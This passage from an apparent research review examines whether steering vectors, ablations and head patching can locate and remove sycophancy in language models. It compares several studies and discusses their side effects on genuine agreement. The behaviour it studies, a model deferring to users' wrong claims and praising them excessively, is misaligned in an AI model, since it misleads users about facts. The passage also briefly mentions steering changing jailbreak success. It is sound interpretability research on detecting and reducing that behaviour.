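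Perhaps 30% of this self-repair came from rescaling. Before a transformer produces its output, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda examined one head on the tokens where it mattered most. Replacing its output with its output on other text amplified the rest of the stream on 91% of those tokens, while setting its output to zero did so on all of them. This is another reason that zero is a poor choice of replacement.

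Both studies ablated layers or heads and measured next-word predictions, so we can't assume the 70% figure holds for a sycophancy direction. More recently, Che and Li suggested that similar compensation could have made their removal effect in Llama, and the rescue effects in both models, smaller than the directions' true contributions. A weak ablation result is therefore only modest evidence that a model doesn't use a direction.

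### Pathways that natural inputs leave dormant

Copying a natural value into the model avoids extreme pushes, but it can still create an activation that no ordinary input would produce. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on sycophantic inputs and 0 on neutral ones, but no later component reads it. The second can make the model defer but is 0 on every ordinary input. The experimenter's direction happens to lie halfway between the two:

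*d* = (1/√2, 1/√2)

A sycophantic input has the activation (1, 0), so its component along *d* is 1/√2. Setting a neutral input's component to that value moves its activation from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2). This activation is outside the natural range, even though its component along *d* is within it. The model may now defer because the change in the second coordinate, from 0 to 1/2, activates a pathway that was inactive on all natural inputs.

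Makelov and colleagues (2024) raised this problem for experiments that copy parts of activations between inputs. Che and Li explain that Makelov and colleagues' construction applies to activations inside MLPs, some of which don't affect what the MLP writes to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argued that the residual stream, where most sycophancy directions come from, is less prone to the problem. Che and Li still accept that their own tests could produce combinations of values that never occur naturally.

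Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the places where causal experiments locate a fact in a network need not be the best places to edit it. Che and Li compare this to the gap between steering and natural values in their own experiments, because in both cases an intervention can succeed without identifying the representation the model uses. The layer where steering reduces sycophancy most isn't necessarily where the model produces it, though it is still a sensible place to intervene.

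### A case where both tests agree

Addition and ablation can also support the same conclusion. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests with a mildly awkward premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The model answered some and asked a clarifying question about others. He used half of the requests to compute a difference-in-means direction for asking a clarifying question, and the other half to test it. He computed the direction from the activation at layer 40 just before the model began its reply.

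Without steering, the model asked for clarification on 40% of the 50 test requests. The rate rose steadily with the amount of the direction that he added:

| *α* | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

He then ablated the direction at all 80 layers, so that later layers couldn't write it back. The number of test requests that drew clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50. When he swapped the two halves and repeated the procedure, it fell from 23 to 5. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of most replies but barely changed the counts, which went from 21 to 19 in the first half and stayed at 23 in the second. The directions from the two halves were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 would mean they were identical.

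This is much better evidence than either test alone. It suggests that the direction accounts for much of what leads the model to ask for clarification, though the model still asked some clarifying questions after the ablation. The strongest pushes were about as long as a typical activation at that layer, so they may well have moved activations outside their natural range, but the effect was already visible at *α* = −3, about a quarter of that length. Ablating the learned direction also changed the text of every reply, and the experiment measured only one behaviour, so we don't know what else depends on the direction.

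### What each pair of results permits

The table below applies these points to a candidate direction *d* for deference. It assumes that random directions of the same size have little effect. An ablation that makes the model more deferential, like Pandey's, counts as a failure to reduce deference, though it shows that the component matters.

| Does adding *d* produce deference? | Does ablating *d* reduce deference? | What one may conclude | What remains possible |
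|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Deference depends partly on *d* at the places tested, and pushing along *d* can produce it. | Other behaviours may depend on *d* too, and other routes to deference may remain. A large push may have worked through an unnatural pathway. |
| Yes | No | Pushing along *d* can make the model defer. This alone is not evidence that the model normally uses *d*. | The model may use *d* but have a backup signal, or later components may compensate. The push may also have reached a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. |
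| No | Yes | Deference needs something that the ablation disrupted. | *d* may be one of several signals that are all required. Alternatively, zero may be far from the neutral value, so that the ablation did general damage. Replacement with a neutral value helps to tell these apart. |
| No | No | There is no evidence that *d* affects deference at the places and strengths tested. | *d* may matter at another layer or token, or backups may hide its role. A different direction may carry the mechanism. |

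## Does steering against sycophancy change only sycophancy?

A steering experiment that counts only sycophantic answers can't show what else the steering changed. For example, the model might also agree less often when users are right. Several researchers have measured other behaviours too, and found side effects ranging from almost none to a drop of nearly a third in the model's agreement with true statements.

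### The first sycophancy vectors

Two experiments that Panickssery ran in 2023 produced early evidence of side effects. *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (Panickssery, 2023) describes the second. The first used Llama-2-7B, a base model not trained for human approval, and a set of opinion questions from Anthropic. In a typical question, a doctoral student says that private companies have too much influence over language research and asks whether the model agrees. Each question appeared twice, once with the answer that matched the user's view and once with the opposite answer. Panickssery recorded the residual stream at the last token, at layer 29 of 32, and averaged the difference between the two versions over 5,000 pairs. Researchers now call this method contrastive activation addition (CAA).

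She then steered the model on TruthfulQA, where no user states a view. Adding the vector made the answers less truthful, and subtracting it made them more truthful. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the model answered "of course, China" with the vector added and said that no one knows for sure with it subtracted. The effect was stronger on TruthfulQA than on questions written to provoke sycophancy, the intended target.

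Panickssery considered two ways a model might store what people believe. It could hold one set of facts and predictions of how particular people's opinions depart from them, such as that three-year-olds are unlikely to know that 7 × 8 = 56. Or it could hold many separate versions of the world, with none marked as the most accurate. If there is one set of facts, a vector that makes the model rely more on what people believe should make it both agree with opinions and repeat common misconceptions more often. She saw no reason to expect this link if the versions are separate, so she took her result as evidence that both behaviours depend on modelling human perspectives.

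The vector might instead encode a confident tone that tends to come with the popular answer, since several of the less truthful answers open with "The answer is, of course". A general habit of saying yes is a poor explanation, because "yes" can't answer a question about where fortune cookies originated. Since this was a base model, whatever the vector acted on can't have come from training on raters' judgements.

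The second experiment used the chat version of the same model and gave similar results. Truthfulness scores on 200 TruthfulQA questions fell as Panickssery added more of the vector. Subtracting it occasionally caused factual errors, which she attributed to the model becoming more disagreeable. The vector also changed text that had little to do with sycophancy. When the model continued a sentence about the values AI systems should focus on, adding the vector made fairness and ethics more likely, while subtracting it favoured accuracy and honesty.

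She hypothesised that steering at a single layer works because the model has "a concentrated decision point" that weighs sounding good against describing reality. Her results would fit that explanation, but they would also fit one in which many components write to the same direction. Turner, one of the developers of CAA, reported that the method only slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. That is a useful check for general damage, but a model could keep its score and still become less likely to tell users they are right when they are.

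### Three behaviours that move separately

The best evidence that steering can be narrower comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues. They built nine sets of simple questions, one on arithmetic and eight on facts such as which country a city is in. They kept only questions that the model reliably got right when nobody stated a view. One requirement was a correct answer in at least 80% of 50 samples. They then used the activation at the end of each reply to compute directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise.

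In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, sycophantic and genuine agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 35. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

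To measure side effects, they steered along one direction at a time and computed a selectivity ratio at each layer:

selectivity = |change in the target behaviour| / |largest change in another behaviour|

They set a small floor on the denominator so that the ratio stayed finite, and averaged the ratios over layers.

| Steering direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 23.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 |
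| Genuine agreement | 17.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Praise | 22.4 | 11.5 | 36.8 |

Averaging the ratio of target change to side effect across layers can exaggerate selectivity. Suppose steering at each of two layers moves the target by 10 points, with side effects of 0.1 and 5 points. The ratios are 100 and 2, which average 51, but the total change in the target is only about four times the total side effect.

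The starting rates are a bigger problem. Half of the users' claims were true and half were false, and the model already answered the questions correctly. Before steering, it therefore endorsed nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. This left Vennemeyer and colleagues room only to raise sycophantic agreement and to lower genuine agreement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues saw sycophantic agreement and agreement with true claims each change while the other stayed still, but a single tendency to agree could produce the same result. This could happen in a model that already endorses every true claim and no false ones. Strengthening the tendency would make the model endorse false claims, but it couldn't endorse any more true ones. Weakening it would make the model reject true claims, but sycophantic agreement couldn't fall below zero.

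The test rules out some side effects. If steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement had simply made the model state falsehoods, genuine agreement would have fallen, and it had plenty of room to fall. The angle between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement in the middle layers is also evidence against a single mechanism controlling both, though Vennemeyer and colleagues note that features with different directions may still be functionally dependent.

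Their test on TruthfulQA questions with a user's suggested answer avoids part of this problem, because Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies before steering. Subtracting the direction lowered that rate by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by only 0.2. Adding the direction raised the two rates by 2.9 and 0.1 points, respectively. These are the study's most relevant results for anyone who wants to remove sycophancy.

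However, only about 6% of replies were genuine agreement before the intervention, so that rate had little room to fall. Relative to their starting rates, sycophantic agreement fell by about 9% and genuine agreement by about 3%. The effect on sycophantic agreement was therefore roughly three times as large in relative terms, compared with more than twenty times as large in percentage points. The 3% figure is imprecise because it reflects a drop of only 0.2 percentage points, or about five replies out of 2,451. After the intervention, the model still agreed with misinformation 45.3% of the time.

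Two other features of the design limit what the experiment shows about independence. To measure praise, the researchers made the model complete the words "you are" and classified the adjective it chose, which provides little evidence about flattery in an ordinary reply. They also introduced users as professors, so that praising them for simple arithmetic would clearly be excessive. With users like these, the experiment could hardly show whether the directions also affect how the model adapts to a beginner or an expert.

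### Deleting a direction from a score

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed directions from recorded activations, which tested whether each behaviour could still be detected, not whether the model still showed it. They collected the directions for one behaviour across all the datasets, deleted the space these directions span, and checked how well the original directions could still identify each behaviour. Removing the sycophantic-agreement directions brought the AUROC for sycophantic agreement down to chance (0.44 to 0.55), while the other two behaviours remained detectable in the later layers.

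Much of this result follows from the geometry. Let the columns of *U* be unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the deleted space, and let *w* be the direction used for scoring. After the deletion, an activation *h* becomes *h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*, and its score is

*h*′·*w* = *h*·(*w* − *UU*ᵀ*w*)

If *w* lies in the deleted space, the expression in brackets is zero, so every example gets the same score and the direction can't separate them. If *w* belongs to another behaviour and is nearly at right angles to the deleted space, the expression almost equals *w*, and the scores barely change. The test mainly confirms that the directions have little overlap, which the cosine similarities had already shown.

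In a later test, the researchers removed the other two behaviours' directions from the steering vector, and steering was still selective. This makes it unlikely that the vector worked only because it overlapped with the other two. But the test doesn't show how often the model would still defer without the sycophantic-agreement directions, and the September 2025 version of the paper, including its appendices, reports no experiment that deletes them from the running model to measure this.

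### Testing both sides of a topic

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) provides the best evidence that steering against sycophancy can also suppress appropriate agreement. Buchan asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about 25 topics, with the user taking each side in turn. For example, the user thinks cats are better pets than dogs in one conversation and the opposite in another. He prompted the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to begin its answer with YES or NO.

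Testing only one side of a topic can miss sycophancy or wrongly suggest it. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but only 16% of the time that films are better, so it seems to have a fairly stable preference for books. On cats and dogs, it agreed with 100% of one group and 95% of the other. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, most of them matters of taste.

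He computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation when the model agreed from the average when it disagreed, and added twice this vector at layer 8. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, from a baseline of 93%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%, from a baseline of 96%. The 96% baseline seems to exclude the statement about humans and dinosaurs, which the model affirmed only 55% of the time before steering. Across all six factual topics, agreement fell by 20%.

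The vector therefore wasn't specific to sycophancy, but it wasn't a blunt push towards "no" either, since that should have lowered both kinds of agreement by similar amounts. This pattern held at several strengths:

| Multiple of the vector | Agreement on sycophantic topics | Agreement with true statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 9% | 72% |

With the steering vector multiplied by four, the model often gave no usable answer. In a smaller control test, steering along a random direction produced a 7-point difference between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 75 points for the real direction.

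Buchan could also predict which topics steering would affect. For each topic, he measured how often the model agreed with each side and took the lower rate, which is high only when the model agrees with both. Its correlation with the size of the steering effect was 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on twelve new ones. One exception was whether zoos are ethical. The model usually agreed with both sides, so the predicted effect was 72%, but the actual effect was 24%.

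### Distinct regions that steering can't tell apart

The difference between the two kinds of agreement might have arisen because the vector pointed towards sycophantic agreement and away from factual agreement. To check, Buchan found the ten directions along which activations varied most within each group and compared the two sets. His measure is 1 when the sets span the same space and 0 when their spaces are at right angles. The result was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.32 for random divisions of the same activations. The two kinds of agreement therefore seem to occupy distinct regions of activation space.

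But the steering vector overlapped with both regions almost equally. The sycophantic directions captured 31% of its squared length and the factual ones 33%. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable from activations without being "writable" by adding a vector to them. He suggests that the different effects might arise later, as the model generates its reply. Alternatively, the distinction might be clear in a few attention heads but blurred in the residual stream, where their outputs are added.

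A difference in topics weakens the evidence for distinct regions. The sycophantic topics were mostly pets, drinks and seasons, while the factual ones included vaccines, evolution and the moon landing. Random splits put every topic in both groups, so those groups would look more alike than the sycophantic and factual ones even if the model had no separate representation of deferential agreement. A fairer control would assign each topic at random to one of the two groups. This problem doesn't affect the steering results.

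The side effect was larger when Buchan removed the instruction to act as a friend. Under a neutral prompt, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time before steering, so there was almost nothing to correct. Adding the vector once still reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. The same steering reduced it only to 97% with the casual prompt and to 93% with a prompt that told the model to act as an expert.

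This result is worrying for anyone who wants to leave such a vector on, because ordinary users rarely ask a chatbot to act as a casual friend. But the experiment was small: the neutral test covered three facts with ten trials each, so a single fact could account for the entire drop. The study also relied on one 8-billion-parameter model, stored at reduced numerical precision. When Buchan tried Mistral-7B, steering lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little to test its specificity.

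Steering can also change behaviours other than agreement. Buchan discusses Li and colleagues (2026), who found that steering vectors for apparently harmless behaviours, including sycophancy, changed how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training) succeed. They could predict the size of the change from the overlap between the steering vector and the direction for refusing requests. Buchan suggests that a similar overlap might explain why his steered model hesitated to affirm true statements.

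### How both results can be right

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that steering is selective and Buchan reports that it isn't, but the studies don't contradict each other. One important difference is that they subtracted different pairs of activations. Suppose disagreement has the activation 0, genuine agreement has *p*, and deferential agreement has *p* + *q*, where *p* represents agreement in general and *q*, at right angles to *p*, represents whatever is specific to deference.

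Subtracting the average for genuine agreement from the average for deferential agreement gives *q*. Removing *q* from an activation would leave genuine agreement untouched. But comparing all agreement with all disagreement gives a mixture. If three-quarters of the agreeing answers are deferential, the direction is

¾(*p* + *q*) + ¼*p* − 0 = *p* + ¾*q*

Subtracting this vector removes all of *p*, so the model also loses its signal for genuine agreement. Buchan's direction came from a comparison of this kind. Vennemeyer and colleagues had examples of sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and disagreement, so they could get a direction closer to *q*.

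The choice of layer probably matters too. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement are nearly indistinguishable in early layers, and their steering became selective only at around layer 20 in Qwen3-30B. Buchan got his largest effects at layer 8 of Llama-3-8B. But his vector also had side effects at layer 16 and did almost nothing at layer 24, so steering at a later layer might not have helped in his model.

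The two studies also steered in different directions. Buchan subtracted agreement from a model that endorsed nearly every true statement, so genuine agreement could fall. Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly added sycophantic agreement, which left genuine agreement no room to rise. Of their tests, only the one on TruthfulQA subtracted sycophancy from a model that already showed a lot of it, and few of that model's replies in the test were genuine agreement.

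In similar models, the results may be closer than they appear. In proportional terms, Buchan's vector reduced sycophantic agreement about six times as much as it reduced agreement with true statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues reported an average selectivity of 6.8 for sycophantic agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. The measures differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, it suggests that the disagreement is partly about how large a side effect must be to count, and neither study set that threshold in advance.

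A direct comparison would use a model that often agrees with both true and false claims. The experimenter would subtract a direction computed from sycophantic and genuine agreement, then measure how far the rate of agreement with each kind of claim falls. The test should include the neutral prompt, because a side effect could easily be smaller in the setting where the experimenter found the direction.

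### One direction for facts and opinions?

Whether a change counts as a side effect also depends on how finely one divides sycophancy. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn compared giving in to a user about a fact with giving in about an opinion. In each conversation, the user makes a claim, the assistant disputes it or takes a neutral position, and the user objects with a phrase such as "No, that's not right." The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each subtype and used each direction to steer both subtypes.

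The two directions were similar in Gemma-3-12B, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, but nearly at right angles in Llama-3.1-8B, where the cosine similarity was −0.11. The table shows how far steering could change the rate of each behaviour, in percentage points.

| Model and behaviour | Own direction | Other subtype's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, facts | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma, opinions | 80 | 82 |
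| Llama, facts | 22 | 11 |
| Llama, opinions | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, steering against either opinion or factual sycophancy in effect steers against both. This fits Panickssery's finding that a vector from opinion questions also affected factual answers. In Llama, the effects were more separate only for the opinion direction, which changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11. The factual direction was hardly selective, changing factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19, so the results don't show a clean double dissociation.

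The probes showed a similar difference between the models. In Llama, a probe trained on factual conversations had an AUROC of 0.91 on new factual conversations but only 0.61 on opinion ones. In Gemma, the corresponding scores were 0.98 and 0.91. However, a classifier that used only the words of the replies did nearly as well as the probes, with AUROCs of 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions in Gemma, and 0.88 and 0.84 in Llama. The probes may therefore transfer between subtypes partly because they detect the wording of an apology.

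A linear probe could distinguish factual sycophancy from opinion sycophancy perfectly in Gemma, but steering with the direction for either one affected both about equally. Linear separability therefore doesn't guarantee that steering can change one kind of sycophancy without changing the other.

In Llama, steering with two separate vectors reduced sycophancy more than steering with one combined vector. With the combined vector, the lowest sycophancy rates that Baez and colleagues reached without spoiling too many replies were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. With two vectors whose strengths they could adjust separately, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. Some improvement was to be expected, because two settings give more chances to find a good combination. The researchers did not measure whether the model still agreed with users who were right.

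### Steering with a vector made for something else

If sycophancy had a single control direction, we would expect effective steering vectors to resemble it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested steering vectors that were not built to reduce sycophancy. The vectors came from a library by Lu and colleagues (2026), who took a model's average activation while it played a role, such as a skeptic or a judge, and subtracted its average activation as the default assistant. Building the vectors required no sycophancy labels, although Kelkar and colleagues did use sycophancy questions to choose how strongly to apply them. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* used a similar method for character traits and extracted a vector for sycophancy itself.

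They gave Gemma-2-27B and Qwen3-32B 300 philosophy questions, in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Their main measure was the model's preference for agreeing, defined as

log P(answer that matches the user's view) − log P(other answer)

They compared three "critical" roles with a CAA vector built from about 2,000 labelled pairs and with random vectors. The table gives the change in this preference, with the change in the percentage of sycophantic answers in brackets.

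| Vector | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 (−8.9) | −1.97 (−20.9) |
| Skeptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 (+3.0) | −0.76 (−1.6) |
| Random, at CAA's strength | −0.22 (−0.5) | −1.10 (−5.3) |

On average, the roles produced 68% of CAA's effect on the preference in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The Qwen figure is less reliable because random vectors at CAA's strength produced more than half of CAA's effect on the preference there, but had little effect in Gemma. The roles also reduced the share of sycophantic answers in Qwen by only about 62% as much as CAA did.

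The cosine similarity between each role vector and the CAA vector was below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, the similarities for the critical roles were zero or positive. Because the CAA vector points towards sycophancy, adding a critical role vector either moved Gemma's activations slightly towards sycophancy along that direction or didn't move them along it at all. Gemma still became less sycophantic, so the effect must have come mainly from the part of the role vector orthogonal to the CAA vector, unless a small push towards sycophancy somehow makes the model less sycophantic.

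A role's name did not reliably predict its effect on sycophancy. Steering towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator did not reliably make Gemma more sycophantic. Adding a contrarian vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but Qwen became less sycophantic when the researchers subtracted it. A vector combining 275 roles reduced Qwen's preference for agreeing by 2.41, more than the vector designed for sycophancy did.

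These vectors presumably change much more than sycophancy, since skeptics also have their own way of speaking. When a user called water an element, Qwen with the Skeptic vector began its answer with "I must respectfully disagree". Without steering, it corrected the mistake more plainly. Kelkar and colleagues did not test general abilities, and they checked for factual errors with only 16 claims, half of them true. Qwen gave the correct fact for all 16 with the Skeptic or Judge vector, as it did with CAA and without steering. With Devil's Advocate, three answers were too unclear to grade. An AI model graded the answers and could see which vector had produced each one.

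That small test has already changed one conclusion. The original abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* claimed that role vectors, unlike CAA, preserved accuracy when the user was right. But keyword scoring had marked a CAA-steered answer as hedging even though it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. Grading the answers by content removed the apparent advantage, and the revised paper dropped the claim.

The original abstract also concluded that sycophancy is better understood as "a persona-level property" than as a single steerable direction. The revised paper claims only that the vectors are geometrically distinct, which is all the evidence supports. Two vectors at right angles can still act through the same mechanism. Suppose a later component responds to the activation's projection onto *r* = (1/√2, 1/√2). Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) increases that projection by 1/√2, although the two vectors have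 a cosine similarity of zero. The CAA and Skeptic vectors could similarly both act on one component that controls deference, or they could reduce sycophancy through entirely different parts of the network.

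## Which parts of the network produce sycophancy, and what else do they do?

To find which parts of the network produce sycophancy, researchers change the output of individual parts, usually attention heads, and measure how the model's answer changes.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the user suggests a wrong answer, and copies an attention head's output from one run into the other. If this shifts the model's answer towards the one it gave in the run the output came from, the head carries information that depends on the suggestion and affects the answer.

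Path patching tests a single connection. One chosen later component receives the copied output, while all the others still receive the original.

Head ablation sets a head's output to zero or replaces it with its average over many prompts (mean-ablation). Zeroing the output removes everything the head does, while patching preserves whatever the head does identically on both prompts.

The effect of a patch is usually measured in logits, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token. Let Δ be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's wrong answer. The share of the model's original preference that a patch restores is

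recovery = (Δ patched − Δ with opinion) / (Δ without opinion − Δ with opinion)

If Δ is 3 when the user states no opinion, −1 when the user states a wrong one, and 1 after patching, the recovery is 2/4, or 50%.

### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey looked for heads involved in both sycophancy and judging facts. For sycophancy, he compared prompts in which a user answered a trivia question wrongly and asked "Am I correct?" with prompts in which the user answered correctly. For judging facts, he asked the model whether a statement was true or false, and compared false statements with true ones. The two tasks used different facts. For each task, he ranked the heads by how much their average output changed between the two kinds of prompt.

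He then took about √*N* heads from the top of each ranking in a model with *N* heads. Two random selections of that size would have about one head in common. Across the twelve models, the real selections shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. Four of the models illustrate the range:

| Model | Heads in total | Heads taken from each ranking | Heads in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
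| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 (66%) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 (79%) |

These rankings measure how much a head's output changes, not whether the change affects the answer. Pandey therefore ranked the heads again in three small models by patching them one at a time. The top 15 heads for the two tasks had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap in Llama is still more than chance, but far less than the first method gave for the same model. The range of 40% to 87% may overstate how many causally important heads the two tasks share, at least in some models.

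The evidence for a shared mechanism is strongest in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, where path patching gave almost the same results for both tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.993 across 275 connections. Some similarity is to be expected, because both comparisons vary whether a claim is correct. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the number of shared heads in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 to 5.

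Silencing these 13 shared heads raised Gemma-2-2B's sycophancy from 28% to 81% without reducing its accuracy on isolated statements. Silencing random heads with equally large output weights had less than a sixth of the effect on the model's preference. So the shared heads help this model contradict users who are wrong.

Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. But he selected them partly because they responded strongly to false statements. The model judged statements just as well without them, so a strong response to false statements is not enough to show what a head does. Either other heads can replace them, or the model never relied on them to judge isolated statements.

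The same procedure found heads with the opposite effect in another model, Qwen3-8B. This model agreed with every user who was wrong, and silencing its 25 shared heads reduced its sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on isolated statements was 50% before and after, which is what guessing would give if half of the statements were true, so we can't tell much from this result about whether silencing the heads damaged the model's knowledge.

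The shared heads also have other uses. In seven models, between 25% and 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also among the top heads when the model followed an instruction to lie. Many of them also responded when the model agreed or disagreed with opinions that have no right answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", but they wrote along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks had small, inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions. Agreement fell by 6.5 points in Llama-3.3-70B, while Gemma-2-2B's logits shifted slightly towards agreeing.

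### Why deleting a "sycophancy" direction raised sycophancy

Deleting the direction that Pandey computed from his sycophancy prompts made Gemma-2-27B agree with every user who was wrong and raised sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B by 27 points. A short calculation shows how his choice of prompts could produce this effect.

Suppose the activation is a sum of a common part *c*, a signal *s* that the user has stated an opinion, and a signal *e* that the opinion is wrong. The averages for the two kinds of prompt are then

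*h*(user wrong) = *c* + *s* + *e*

*h*(user right) = *c* + *s*

Subtracting one from the other leaves *e* and cancels *s*, the signal that might push the model to defer, because users state an opinion in both kinds of prompt. If the model objects only when *e* is present, deleting *e* makes it agree with every user.

The direction's effect on the output supports this explanation. In Gemma, moving towards the "user wrong" end of the direction promoted words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing", while moving towards the other end promoted "yup", "agreed" and "yes". Chen and colleagues likewise argue that heads found by contrasting right and wrong opinions probably reflect truthfulness rather than the opinion itself.

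This may also explain a conflict with Genadi and colleagues, who found little overlap between sycophancy and truth directions. They derived their sycophancy direction by contrasting replies in which the model gave in with replies in which it held firm, so it was less likely to resemble a truth direction. Pandey instead attributes their result to differences in prompt format.

### Does a large model need these heads?

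In Llama-3.1-70B, mean-ablating the 57 shared heads changed the sycophancy rate by only 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to +17. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, arguing that because the 57 heads make up only 1.1% of the model's attention heads, others can perform the same function when these are ablated. A simpler reading is that the model doesn't need these particular heads to avoid sycophancy.

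Some of his results suggest that the signal is spread over many components. Patching the shared heads restored about 13% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, while patching random heads restored less than 1%. Deleting the direction from the residual stream, which cancels the contributions of all components at once, raised sycophancy by 10.5 points. These results would be expected if many heads wrote along one direction, even if none compensated for the others. The shared heads could contribute a small part of a signal that comes mostly from elsewhere.

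Redundancy explains the results for Llama-3.3-70B less well. On Pandey's measure of necessity, a positive score means a model needed the ablated heads. The shared heads scored −20.1% and random heads −3.4%. If the shared heads were merely redundant, their score should be near zero, although backup components could in principle overcompensate. By contrast, setting the same heads' outputs to zero shifted the model's preference 27 times as much as zeroing comparable random heads, but zero may lie outside the range of their normal outputs.

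Pandey also suggests that mean-ablation had little room to change this model's behaviour because its sycophancy rate was only 3.5%. That can't be the reason if ablation is expected to raise sycophancy, as it did in Gemma-2-2B, because the rate had plenty of room to rise. Deleting the direction raised it by 27 points.

Without an experiment that also ablates the suspected backups or freezes later components, the simpler reading is at least as plausible for the 70-billion-parameter models. Components other than attention heads are also involved. In Qwen2.5-72B, ablating some late MLPs strongly affected whether the model agreed but barely changed what the shared heads wrote along the direction.

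### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Chen and colleagues used a comparison better suited to finding deference. They asked four-option science questions from MMLU with and without a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)." They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion and wrongly with it. A wrong opinion could change Llama-3.1-8B's answer on 32.8% of the questions it otherwise reliably answered correctly.

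A head that affects the answer in this comparison might carry the user's opinion, or it might help produce whichever answer the model has selected. To separate these roles, the researchers added a third version of each question that stated no opinion but swapped the letters of two answers, which changed the correct letter. Heads in the later layers affected the answer both when a user stated an opinion and when the letters were swapped, and their effects in the two cases were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.85). A group of heads in earlier layers affected the answer only when a user stated an opinion.

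A probe on the output of these earlier "opinion heads" could identify the answer the user had named, but not the correct answer. The later heads carried whichever answer the model was about to give. This suggests that the user's opinion diverts an ordinary process for retrieving answers.

The table shows how far patching reduced sycophancy from a starting rate of 100%, since the researchers had kept only sycophantic cases. It also shows the most that setting a single head to zero raised accuracy when the user was wrong, and the most that it lowered accuracy when the user stated no opinion. These two results may come from different heads.

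| Model | Heads patched | Sycophancy left | Largest gain from ablating one head | Largest loss from ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 13.1% | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

The losses show that at least some opinion heads have another function. Chen and colleagues point out that patching doesn't reveal such functions, because it preserves whatever a head does whether or not an opinion is present. For the ablation that removed most of the sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, they therefore ranked the heads by how well the model performed without each one.

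Mostly the same heads carried the user's opinion in several formats. When users described an answer without naming it, as in "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen, eight of the ten most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B were the same as when users named the answer. Eight of ten also matched for open-ended trivia questions, and for conversations in which the user proposed a wrong answer after the model had given the right one. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four matched.

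Further tests suggest that the opinion heads carry something like a pointer to the user's answer. The researchers copied a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one and measured whether the model became more likely to give the first question's wrong answer. Opinion heads had only about a fifth of the effect of the later answer heads. The meaning of their output seems to depend on the original prompt, as the meaning of "the second option" would.

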